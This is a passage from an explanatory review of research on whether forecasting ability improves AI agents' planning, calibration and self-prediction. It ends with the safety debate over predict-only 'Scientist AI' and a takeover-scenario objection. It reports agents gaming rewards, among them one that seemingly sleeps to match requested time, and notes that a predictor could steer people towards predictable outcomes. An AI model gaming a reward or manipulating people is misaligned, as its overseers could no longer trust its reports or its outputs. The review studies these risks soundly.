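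These gains are small given how much the predictions improved. Gemma predicted the exact reply in ALFWorld 3.6% of the time without its memory and 52.9% of the time with it. One reason is that a prediction matters only if it changes what the agent does, and Gemma changed its draft action at only 5% to 17% of the steps where it saw a prediction. The agent also sees the real reply immediately after acting, so it can often correct a mistake. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the memory before each new trajectory in ScienceWorld, the share of exact predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a similar test of planning, they cleared the memory after all five attempts at a task, and the agent's success fell by only about one point.

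Lu and colleagues reran WorldEvolver and found that it solved fewer tasks than an agent without predictions in four of six settings. With GPT-5.4-mini on ALFWorld, it solved 30.6% of tasks, compared with 48.5% for the agent without predictions. Because Lu and colleagues propose a rival planner, the true effect may lie between their results and the original ones.

Filtering is one of the few obvious uses an agent has for practice at forecasting events, because it works only if the model's confidence reflects how often it is right. Even with better calibration, the predictions that pass the filter may be mostly routine ones the agent could have guessed, such as that opening a drawer will open it. The agent would benefit most from a warning about a surprising result, but the model rarely predicts the wording of such a result with 99.99% confidence.

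### Training a model to use its own predictions

Agents might use predictions better if they learned to make them as part of their own reasoning. *Internalizing the Future*, by Zhang and colleagues, trains a 2-billion-parameter model to do this in three stages.

In the first stage, the team inserted notes at random steps in records of agents at work, which totalled about 200 billion tokens. Each note summarised what happened later in the record and gave another model's estimate of the chance of success. The small model learned to predict these notes along with the rest of the records. In the second stage, it learned to write a note in a fixed format before each action. In the third stage, reinforcement learning rewarded it for completing the task, naming keywords that later appeared in the record, and accurately estimating the chance of success.

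The reward for the estimates used a formula, based on the Brier score, that Chandak and colleagues also used as part of the reward for their event forecaster. This is therefore a rare case of an agent trained with a forecasting reward, though the agent forecasts its own success rather than events in the news.

The order of the stages matters. On seven sets of questions that the model answered with the help of a search tool, teaching the note format without the first stage lowered the average score from 38.2% to 37.4%. With the first stage, it raised the score from 39.9% to 41.8%. Without the first stage, the model learned to write notes that looked like forecasts but had little connection to what happened next. The first stage still helped after ordinary reinforcement learning, but the gap shrank from 4.4 points to 2.1:

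| Version after reinforcement learning | Average score on search questions (%) |
|---|---|
| No notes, ordinary agent records | 46.1 |
| Notes taught without the first stage, ordinary reward | 47.0 |
| All stages, notes without a success estimate, ordinary reward | 48.7 |
| All stages, notes with a success estimate, ordinary reward | 49.1 |
| All stages, success estimate, rewards for accurate notes | 50.6 |

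Adding only the success estimate raised the score from 48.7% by 0.4 points, and adding the rewards for accuracy raised it by another 1.5, to the full method's 50.6%. The team concludes from the total difference that the estimate is crucial, but most of the gain came with the rewards. On competition mathematics, the full method averaged 29.5%, against 28.0% for the model without notes. Rewarding accurate predictions thus seems to help an agent a little, at least in a very small model.

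The model also earns a bonus for steps at which it states a high chance of success, which is meant to steer it towards promising plans. This works only while the accuracy reward keeps the estimates realistic. Otherwise, the model could earn the bonus by becoming overconfident.

### Comparing several plans

Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities, much as Lu and colleagues' agent does when it plans. That agent compares up to eight actions by their predicted scores, where lower is better. In one ScienceWorld task, it had to focus on an object before picking it up. It gave picking the object up immediately a score of 40 out of 100 and focused on it instead. The score for picking it up then fell to 10. An agent without predictions skipped the focusing step and failed.

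With Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, the planner solved 65.7% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 20.1% for a standard agent. A version that proposed only one action per step solved 60.4%, so comparing options accounts for about 5 points of the 46-point gain. On ScienceWorld, proposing two or four actions was worse than proposing one (38.9% and 40.0% against 43.3%), and proposing eight was better (46.7%).

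Most of the gain must therefore come from other parts of the system. The planner has a memory of past steps, a separate scoring stage, and a final stage that can reject the proposed action. It also takes 6.7 seconds per step, compared with 0.5 for the standard agent. Part of the gain may come from thinking longer, which could be measured with a control that reasons for the same amount of time without predicting anything.

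*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the quality of predictions matters. Its agent makes up to 16 complete attempts at a task in a simulation, then carries out the one it judges most likely to succeed. It can't try them all for real because they would interfere with each other, for example if one deleted a file that the others needed to read.

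Before predicting each simulated step, Li and colleagues' simulator can make up to six read-only queries to the real system, such as opening a customer's record, and can run short programs to compute exact results. This helps when one fact determines where to look for the next. For example, a customer's record may list an account, the account may list a policy, and the policy may contain an exception that determines whether a refund goes through. If each of three look-ups points to one of ten possible records, looking them up in sequence takes at most four reads. A system that has to choose all its records in advance may need to read hundreds.

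They compared this simulator with one that predicts everything from a single prompt and with the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model, which Alibaba trained to predict environments. The tests covered customer service, everyday phone apps and office work. The table shows success rates for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, averaged over the eight settings in the published results.

| Simulator | 1 attempt (%) | 4 attempts (%) | 16 attempts (%) |
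|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 11.3 | 16.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 31.4 | 41.9 | 48.9 |
| Looks up facts first | 44.6 | 53.3 | 61.3 |

Better simulators led to much better results even with a single attempt, because the agent writes its plan in response to the simulated replies. Going from 1 to 16 attempts added about 10 points with the worst simulator and about 17 with each of the others. This fits the Diplomacy result, where considering more options barely helped an agent whose model couldn't predict its opponents. For choosing among plans, improving a poor simulator to a decent one seems to matter most, since extra attempts helped no more with the best simulator than with Qwen-AgentWorld.

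Li and colleagues' simulator works much like a forecasting bot that does its own research, so training a model to forecast events might help it more in this role than in predicting from memory what a command will print. However, most of the useful evidence for the simulator is in databases and files, not news articles, and Li and colleagues didn't test a model trained to forecast events.

### Choosing research experiments

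Testing an idea for improving a language model can take a full training run. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to how a small language model is built or trained, such as a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's parameters). They estimate that testing the 25,600 proposals in a typical reinforcement learning run would take about 1.15 million hours of chip time and cost over $16 million. Instead, they gave GPT-6 Sol the results of 100 real experiments, asked it to predict how much each proposal would help, and used its predictions as the reward for training Qwen.

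Training on predicted results led to better choices in reality. On tasks held out from training, the trained model's proposals improved ordinary language models by an average of 0.0171 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. GPT-6 Sol's own proposals improved them by 0.0065, while the untrained Qwen model's proposals made them worse by 0.0079. The share of proposals that made the language models worse fell from 70% to 39%.

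Lin and colleagues got the best results when they kept correcting the predictor during training. The average gain was 17.1, compared with 14.8 when they used a fixed set of 200 results, with the same total number of real experiments. They also measured how often the predictor picked the better of two proposals for the same task, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A predictor that kept its original 100 records was right 72% of the time early in training but only 37% by the end of a longer run, because training had steered the proposals towards whatever the predictor overrated. For example, it expected one change of optimiser to help when the change did considerable harm. Proposals for the family of models involved grew from 30% to 79% of the total.

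Lin and colleagues prevented this by running the proposals that the predictor rated highest and adding the real results to its records. The corrected predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%, and proposals for the affected family fell to 8% of the total after the first correction. Testing randomly chosen proposals instead reduced the average gain from 17.1 to 10.8. Testing the highest-rated proposals is a practical remedy for the optimizer's curse because it can reveal errors among the options the agent is about to choose. The results also suggest that a predictor can be useful without being very accurate. But the remedy requires real experiments, which a model trained only on news events would never run.

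### From a forecast to a bet

Prediction markets let a forecaster act on its probabilities by betting. Traders have taken an interest in AI forecasting. The invited speakers at ICML's 2026 forecasting workshop included a researcher who leads work on a forecaster at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, and the head of research at the prediction market Kalshi. But making money takes more than good probabilities, because the trader also has to decide how much to bet and at what price.

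Suppose a share costs 50p and pays £1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A forecaster correctly believes the event has a 60% chance, so each share makes an average profit of 10p. The forecaster starts with £100 and makes 20 such bets in a row, staking the same fraction of its money each time. The table shows how much it ends up with if it wins 12 bets, the expected number at a 60% chance, or 10, the expected number if the market price were right.

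| Fraction staked on each bet | Money left after 12 wins | Money left after 10 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £135 | £90 |
| 20% | £150 | £66 |
| 40% | £95 | £17 |
| 60% | £18 | £1 |

A forecaster that stakes 40% or more of its funds on each bet loses money, even if its forecasts are perfect and it wins as often as it expected. If it stakes 60% and loses, it needs a 150% gain to recover, but a win at the same stake brings only 60%. Large stakes still give the highest average result over all possible sequences of wins and losses, but a few very lucky sequences account for nearly all of that average.

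The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the fraction of a trader's money to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run. If p is the probability and c the price, the fraction is (p − c) / (1 − c), which is 20% when p = 0.6 and c = 0.5. The formula assumes that p is correct. If the market is right instead, the same 20% stake turns £100 into £66. A sensible trader therefore also considers how much to trust its forecast over the price. If it considers both equally reliable, it might settle on 55% and stake only 10%.

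This question is especially important because traders choose which bets to make. A forecaster that bets only when it disagrees with the market will often bet on its own mistakes, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench suggests that the problem is serious for current systems, since no forecaster on the benchmark reliably beat the market prices it was given.

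A forecaster that predicts better than the market can also lose money if it buys too many shares, because the price rises as it buys. Suppose a share pays £1 if an event happens and is listed at 58p, and the forecaster knows the true chance is 60%. It wants 1,000 shares, but sellers offer only 200 at 59p, another 300 at 61p and 500 at 63p. Buying them all costs £616 for shares worth £600 on average, an expected loss of £16. Buying only the first 200 has an expected profit of £2.

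A forecaster with a worse Brier score can make more money than one with a better score. Suppose there are 100 questions, all priced at 50p. The price is right on 90 of them, but on the other 10 the true chance is 80%. A forecaster that copies the price gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 and has no reason to trade. A second forecaster answers 80% on the 10 mispriced questions but is off by 20 percentage points on the other 90, so its expected score is worse, at 0.277. If it buys one share of the side it rates more likely on each question, it gains an average of 30p on each of the 10 mispriced questions and breaks even on the rest. After trading costs of 1p per share, it expects to earn £2. Developers who choose a trading model by its forecasting score could therefore choose a less profitable one.

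### Accurate forecasts and dangerous actions

An agent with good forecasts can also take reckless risks. Suppose the server's disk is full, and the agent finds a folder that seems to contain old logs. Deleting the folder would avoid a £50 call to the engineer, but there is a 1% chance that it contains the only copy of the shop's orders, which would cost £20,000 to lose. Even if the agent forecasts that risk correctly, deleting the folder is a bad choice, because the expected loss of £200 is more than the £50 saved. Deletion would make sense only if the chance of losing the orders were below 0.25%. An agent that takes the same 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one such loss.

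Training with the Brier score barely rewards a model for getting such small probabilities right. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% would lead the agent to delete the folder, but correcting it to 1% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.000081. Moving a forecast from 20% to 30% when the true chance is 30% improves the score by 0.01, over 120 times as much. Under a logarithmic score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the second correction improves the expected score only twice as much as the first. Turtel and colleagues used a logarithmic score for their 2026 model, while most of the other event-forecasting experiments used the Brier score.

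A better scoring rule would only partly solve the problem. Disasters with a 1% chance occur in about one of every 100 questions, so a model needs many questions to learn to tell 1% from 0.1%. The agent also has to know what the orders are worth, which it doesn't learn from forecasting questions.

### Forecasting scores and agent scores across models

A correlation between forecasting skill and agent performance across current models would be weak evidence that forecasting skill helps agents, because larger models with more training tend to be better at both.

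Suppose models' forecasting scores correlate at 0.9 with general ability, and their agent scores correlate at 0.8 with it. If general ability were the only link between the two scores, they would still correlate at about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The correlation across models would be strong even if forecasting skill did nothing to help them act.

Scores on Lee and colleagues' Freeciv benchmark had a correlation of 0.43 with ForecastBench scores and 0.48 with a general index of capabilities. If ForecastBench scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the same index, general ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.43 between the two tests. The 0.9 is an assumption, but the calculation shows that the published figures are compatible with the tests sharing no specific forecasting skill. A correlation between forecasting and acting would be even harder to interpret, because they are less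 alike than two forecasting tests.

Statisticians can try to remove the effect of general ability by calculating a partial correlation. If forecasting and agent scores had a correlation of 0.75 in the example above, the partial correlation would be (0.75 − 0.72) / √((1 − 0.81)(1 − 0.64)), or about 0.11. With 30 models, its standard error would be about 0.2, too large to distinguish the result from zero. The adjustment can also hide part of any real benefit to agents, because indices of general ability often include agent benchmarks.

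Even a clear partial correlation wouldn't show which skill helps the other. Modern forecasters are simple agents, so training a model heavily on agent tasks may also improve its forecasts. The experiments with simulators avoid some of these problems because they give the same agent better or worse predictions and compare the results. But they don't test whether practice at forecasting events such as elections would teach an agent to make those predictions itself.

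## How well agents and people predict their own performance

An exact simulator shows an agent what each command will do, but most plans also depend on which commands the agent chooses later. Suppose the shop's database is damaged, and the agent can repair it in place or restore last night's backup. If the agent makes no ruinous mistakes, the repair works 95% of the time and the backup 70% of the time. But the repair is delicate, and the agent would avoid a ruinous mistake only 40% of the time, compared with 95% for the backup. The repair's overall chance of success is therefore 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%, and the backup's is 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%. An agent that knows the server perfectly but thinks it has a 90% chance of avoiding a ruinous mistake during the repair expects the repair to succeed 85.5% of the time, so it picks the worse plan. Better forecasts about the server wouldn't correct its overconfidence.

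To predict the effects of its actions, an agent must predict its own later choices, just as a Diplomacy player must predict the opponents' orders. It has an advantage in predicting itself because it can run its own policy inside a world model and see what it does. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that with a perfect world model this would give the exact distribution of the agent's future actions.

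They also trained separate networks to predict the next five moves of agents playing Sokoban, to test how much an agent's plan reveals about its behaviour. One agent, MuZero, searches through a learned world model before each move. A network that saw only the position and MuZero's current move predicted all five moves correctly 40% of the time. When it also saw MuZero's plan, it did so 87% of the time. For agents that don't plan explicitly, seeing their internal states improved predictions only moderately. An explicit plan can therefore be a good forecast of an agent's behaviour, at least over five moves of a puzzle.

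Language models have trouble predicting even a single answer of their own. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the best models struggled to anticipate basic properties of their responses, such as whether they would refuse a request. When they were asked to write factual questions they couldn't answer, nearly all of them wrote ones they clearly knew the answer to.

### Stated and actual success

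Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate the chance that a coding agent built on the same model would solve each of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. In one version, the model gave its estimate before the work began and could read the project's files but not change or run anything. In another, it gave its estimate after reviewing the finished code change. In the third, it had to look for bugs in the change first.

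| Model | Tasks solved (%) | Estimate before (%) | Estimate after (%) | Estimate after looking for bugs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 |

Every average estimate is far too high. The Brier scores range from 0.26 to 0.77, so all the models would have done better by answering 50% every time. Their estimates were also weak predictors of which tasks would succeed. In pairs of one solved and one failed task, Claude's estimate beforehand was higher for the solved task 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Claude estimated again after seeing the finished work, the figure was 55%. The margins of error overlap, so the review may not have made the estimates worse, but it didn't clearly improve them.

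Correcting the overconfidence would not have made the estimates very useful. Claude's estimates before starting the tasks had a Brier score of 0.34 and were 37 percentage points too high on average. Subtracting 37 points from each would lower the score by 0.37², to about 0.20. Answering 27%, Claude's success rate, for every task also scores about 0.20.

Weaker models seem to be more overconfident than stronger ones. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate, from the task description alone, their chance of solving tasks in a command-line terminal.

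| Model | Easier tasks solved (%) | Overestimate (points) | Harder tasks solved (%) | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 13 | 62.3 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 22 | 31.5 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 38 | 21.6 | 41 |

All three models lowered their estimates on the harder tasks by nearly as much as their success rates fell. The estimates reflected the difficulty of the tasks much better than the models' own ability. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. That training raised the success rate on the easier set by 13 percentage points, but the average estimate was about 77% for Tmax-9B and 80% for the original model. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

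This suggests overconfidence could shrink as models improve, even if they learn nothing about themselves. A model that always predicts it will solve about 75% of its tasks becomes well calibrated on average once it solves 75%.

Asking models about something other than their confidence may also be a better way to gauge a task's difficulty. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), models' ratings of how much effort a task would take tracked their success better than their stated confidence did. The difference was larger on hard tasks, where even large models' stated confidence remained badly calibrated.

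### Estimates during the task

Agents learn a lot as they work, but there is only weak evidence that this improves their estimates of whether they will succeed. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Claude to estimate its chance of success, its average answer fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three-quarters. But it fell about as much on the tasks Claude went on to solve as on those it failed. Claude succeeded on 27% of the tasks, so it had gone from overconfident to underconfident.

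Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than they had been at the first step. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

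The different set-ups may explain why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent judged its own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had another copy of the model look for signs of confusion in the record. People, too, may find it easier to notice when someone else is stuck than when they are stuck themselves.

A model's internal activations may provide better information. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations and could predict eventual failure from the first round of interaction. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that standard measures of a model's uncertainty were poor predictors of failure until the end of a long task, and recommends retrying finished attempts rather than interrupting unfinished ones. The two results may be compatible, because a classifier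 trained on known outcomes can learn to identify tasks that are hard for the agent without detecting anything that goes wrong during the attempt.

### Time and tokens

Agents also misjudge the resources their work will use, overestimating some and underestimating others. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models predict how many tokens they would use on 500 software tasks. The models could inspect the project first, but all of them underestimated, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Some error is unavoidable, since the highest token count across four runs of the same task was typically about twice the lowest. But this variation doesn't explain why the estimates were consistently too low. An agent rereads its whole record at every step, so the total can reach millions of tokens, and the models' estimates didn't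 rise accordingly.

When models predict how long a task will take them, they mostly err in the other direction, by overestimating. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), GPT-5's estimates for short tasks were typically six times too long, and GPT-4o's were nearly four times too long. The models predicted they would need minutes, as a person might, for tasks that took them seconds. GPT-5 also judged duration by how hard a task sounded. In 11 pairs where the task with the harder-sounding label was quicker, it correctly picked the slower task only twice.

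Newer agents are better at predicting how long tasks will take them, but they still tend to overestimate. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed them on the same tasks with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast (minutes) | Median actual time (minutes) | Forecasts too long (%) | Typical error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
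| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 13 | 63 | 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 10 | 66 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 6 | 83 | 3.8 |

The forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, so dividing Sol's forecasts by three could remove much of its error. After a task, the agents could say quite accurately how long it had taken, mostly by reading timestamps and other clues in their records. Without those clues, Sol's typical error in these later estimates grew from a factor of 1.07 to a factor of 5.4.

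Astra was much better at working for a requested time than at forecasting how long it would need. It typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.18. In 14 of 158 runs with readable records, it appeared to finish early and then sleep to fill the remaining time. An agent rewarded for predicting its own running time could therefore earn a perfect score by giving a generous estimate and sleeping until the time was up.

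### Choosing which tasks to accept

Barkan and colleagues tested whether self-estimates affect decisions by offering models nine contracts, one after another, for short programming tasks. A model earned $1 for a success, lost $1 for a failure, and could decline any contract. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Each model could see its earlier results when it considered the next offer.

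The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. For example, an agent that overestimates its chances by 30 points will think a contract with a 40% chance of success has a 70% chance, accept it, and lose 20 cents on average.

Experience helped some models but not others. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. Sonnet became profitable by requiring a higher estimated chance of success before it accepted a task. It already had some ability to rank tasks by how likely it was to succeed, and that ability did not improve. This is the best evidence that correcting overconfidence can improve an agent's decisions, although the tasks were short and the models had to answer without reasoning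 first.

Estimates can also help an agent decide when to give up. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models estimate at every step how much more of their budget they would need, or report that the task had become impossible. The models underestimated how much they would need more often than they overestimated it in all 20 combinations of model and environment. In failed runs, they usually detected the failure only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping whenever the model judged the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, and lowered the success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

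### Training agents to predict their own success

Training can improve a model's predictions of its own performance. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether a task was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Predicting the remaining cost was harder. Even after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the ranges the model predicted contained the true cost at most 47% of the time.

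In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a model to state, with every action, the chance that it would eventually complete the task. The reward included a Brier score, which compared these estimates with the final outcome. In ALFWorld, the average gap between the stated chance of success and the actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. The training omitted a step in GRPO that can cause overconfidence.

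The agent mostly learned which tasks were too hard for it. From its first step, it could recognise many of the tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Knowing that a repair is too hard helps an agent decide whether to wake the engineer, but it needs to know which attempt will work to choose between two ways of doing the repair.

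Hathidara also shows that such estimates can easily look better than they are. In recorded runs from three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained agent did in two of them, ALFWorld and TextWorld. Studies that pool all the steps of a task can therefore credit an agent with self-knowledge when its estimates only track how long it has been working.

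### From outside events to oneself

No published study appears to have measured one model's calibration on both world events and agent tasks under the same conditions. Separate studies allow a rough comparison for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.169 on Lee and colleagues' ordinary Freeciv questions and 0.34 when predicting its own success before attempting Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks. The questions differ in difficulty and wording, so the size of the gap means little, but the model made useful forecasts about a simulated world and poor ones about its own performance.

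*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, though it involves no agent tasks. Models gave probabilities for the results of football matches and separately rated their confidence in each forecast. The probabilities roughly matched how often the results occurred, but the confidence ratings were not well calibrated as probabilities of being right. Forecasts with higher confidence were still more accurate, and the models' favoured result was correct 73% of the time in the most confident group, compared with 50% in the least confident group.

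The SimpleQA result from Chandak and colleagues is the main evidence in the other direction, since their model became better calibrated about its factual answers after training on news events. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this kind of transfer is limited. Its trained predictors of whether a model would answer a question correctly worked on new sets of questions from the same field, but much less well in a different field, such as mathematics instead of factual recall. Tasks such as repairing a server differ from both of these fields more than the two differ from each other.

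There is also a reason to expect little transfer from forecasting events to predicting one's own performance. A model can learn from old news how often proposed laws fail, but its training text contains little about its own abilities, because people wrote most of that text before the model existed. The text does describe human experience, which would explain why models expect a task to take them as long as it would take a human.

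### The planning fallacy

People also misjudge their own work, despite a lifetime of experience. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to expect a project to go to plan even when you know that most similar projects ran late.

In the first study in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis how long they would need. On average, the students predicted 34 days but took 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. They also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as possible, and that average, about 49 days, was too short as well.

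The later studies looked for the cause. When people thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned similar work they had done before. When they did remember missing a deadline, they tended to blame something temporary and unusual. Buehler and colleagues then had some students recall when they typically finished such assignments and describe how they might finish the current one at the same point. On average, these students' predictions were not too optimistic. Recalling past assignments without making this connection helped much less.

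In the last study, observers overestimated how long other people would take to finish, and they relied more on those people's past records. Detailed knowledge of their own plans therefore seems to be part of why people misjudge when they will finish.

Kahneman described this as the difference between an inside view, a prediction based on the details of the case, and an outside view, a prediction based on how similar cases turned out. His example is a team he joined to write a school textbook, whose members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

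Reference-class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and adjusts the estimate accordingly. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, applied it to British transport planning in 2004. Based on past cost overruns, he recommended adding 40% to rail project budgets for a 50% chance of staying within them, and 57% for an 80% chance.

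This remedy is easier to apply to agents than to people, because developers can run the same agent on hundreds of similar tasks and record the results. Kaddour and colleagues did something similar when they rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to match its actual results. Rescaling cut the calibration error to 0.01, while asking the model to look for bugs reduced it only from 0.42 to 0.30. But rescaling doesn't change how the model ranks tasks, and GPT's ranking was poor. Someone also has to choose the reference class, which is hard for a plan unlike any the agent has tried.

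### What forecasting training did for people

The closest human parallel to training a model on event questions is the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast geopolitical events in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Some of them received under an hour of training in forecasting habits, including looking for comparable past cases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reported that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years compared with a control group. Don Moore and colleagues found in 2017 that forecasters in the project were only about 3 percentage points overconfident, and that training combined with teamwork reduced their overconfidence to 1 point.

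These experiments measured forecasts of world events, not whether the trained volunteers became better at planning or at predicting when they would finish their own projects. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested transfer in an older experiment, *Training for Calibration* (1980). They gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each, with detailed feedback. Calibration improved a lot, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

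### How far the comparison goes

People and models both overrate their chances of success, but their biases differ in other ways. People underestimate how long their work will take, while agents mostly overestimate it. People also judge others more pessimistically than themselves, but models show no consistent bias of this kind. In a small test of 25 tasks by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own model's work 23 points higher on average than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's work 19 points higher than its own.

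The causes probably differ too. Buehler and colleagues' students had relevant experience and didn't use it. A language model usually starts a task with no memory of earlier attempts, so it may simply lack the information. The human research still suggests testing whether a model that is given its record connects it to the task at hand. Barkan and colleagues' contracts came close to this, since the models could see their earlier results. After failing about half of their tasks, all the models still predicted they would succeed on more than half of the next ones.

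## The argument over building forecasters as a safety measure

Some researchers want to build AI systems that only predict and leave the acting to people, because many of the risks from AI agents come from their actions in the world. If practice at forecasting also makes models better agents, this plan could increase the danger it aims to reduce. Researchers have argued about this for over a decade but have made few measurements.

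### The case for systems that predict but don't act

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the idea of "tool AI" in 2011. His main example, quoted in Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, then leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the route. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software, so even a very capable AI could remain a tool.

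AI forecasters fit this description fairly well. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch's forecaster for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040, a goal of some philanthropists. In five minutes and for $8, it gave an estimate of 7%, with its reasons and 212 sources. Another company's forecaster gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. All three estimates could be wrong, but a donor can read the reasons, and nothing happens until the donor decides.

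In *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a 2026 post on the blog Metal Ivy, a writer who has trained forecasting models argues that rewarding a model for predicting what will happen is safer than rewarding it for answers that users like. The model can also be given read-only access to the world until it answers. According to the post, a strongly superhuman forecaster could solve most of humanity's problems, more slowly than an AI that acts but with less risk of killing everyone.

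The most developed proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and founder of the nonprofit LawZero. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that generates theories to explain its data and uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to any question. They argue that an AI can become dangerous in the way they fear only if it has intelligence, ways to affect the world and goals of its own. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would output only probabilities, and its training would give it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. They want to use it to speed up science, to check the actions of other AIs, and to study whether anyone can build superintelligent agents safely.

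A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, added a mathematical argument that relies on two features of the training. First, the training data present most human writing as "someone claimed X" rather than as "X", so the model learns to explain what people write, including their lies, instead of imitating it. Second, the training never rewards the model for the effects of its answers. By contrast, training today's assistants to please users means training them to "care" about those effects, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* puts it.

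Under these conditions, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the data equally well. The second is the factor by which training can raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it 1,000-fold, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because a predictor would have to give many coordinated false assurances to cause the harms they consider. They expect the factor to be modest because nothing in the training favours such predictors. Both expectations rest on argument, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the proof, mentions proposed experiments but no results.

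The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the predictor. It also doesn't cover current AI forecasters, which developers build from models trained to imitate human text. Training on past events comes close to meeting the second condition, since the outcome is already fixed when the model answers. That would change if people acted on a model's forecasts and developers then rewarded the model according to what happened, because the model could earn a higher reward by steering people towards predictable outcomes.

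### The objection, step by step

The opposing argument is that training on event questions improves prediction, which improves planning, which makes agents more capable and therefore possibly more dangerous.

Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), a work of fiction, describes this path. Engineers want agents that can think ahead, so they train them to forecast events that the training data don't cover. They then add research skills, and the model learns to predict the results of machine-learning experiments. Supporters of forecasting training welcome some of the same links. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* lists general AI agents among its applications, and the Metal Ivy post gives better planning as a hoped-for benefit. In an online discussion of whether calibration from forecasting generalises, one commenter suggested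 having models forecast the consequences of their own decisions, and added that this had obvious implications for building capabilities.

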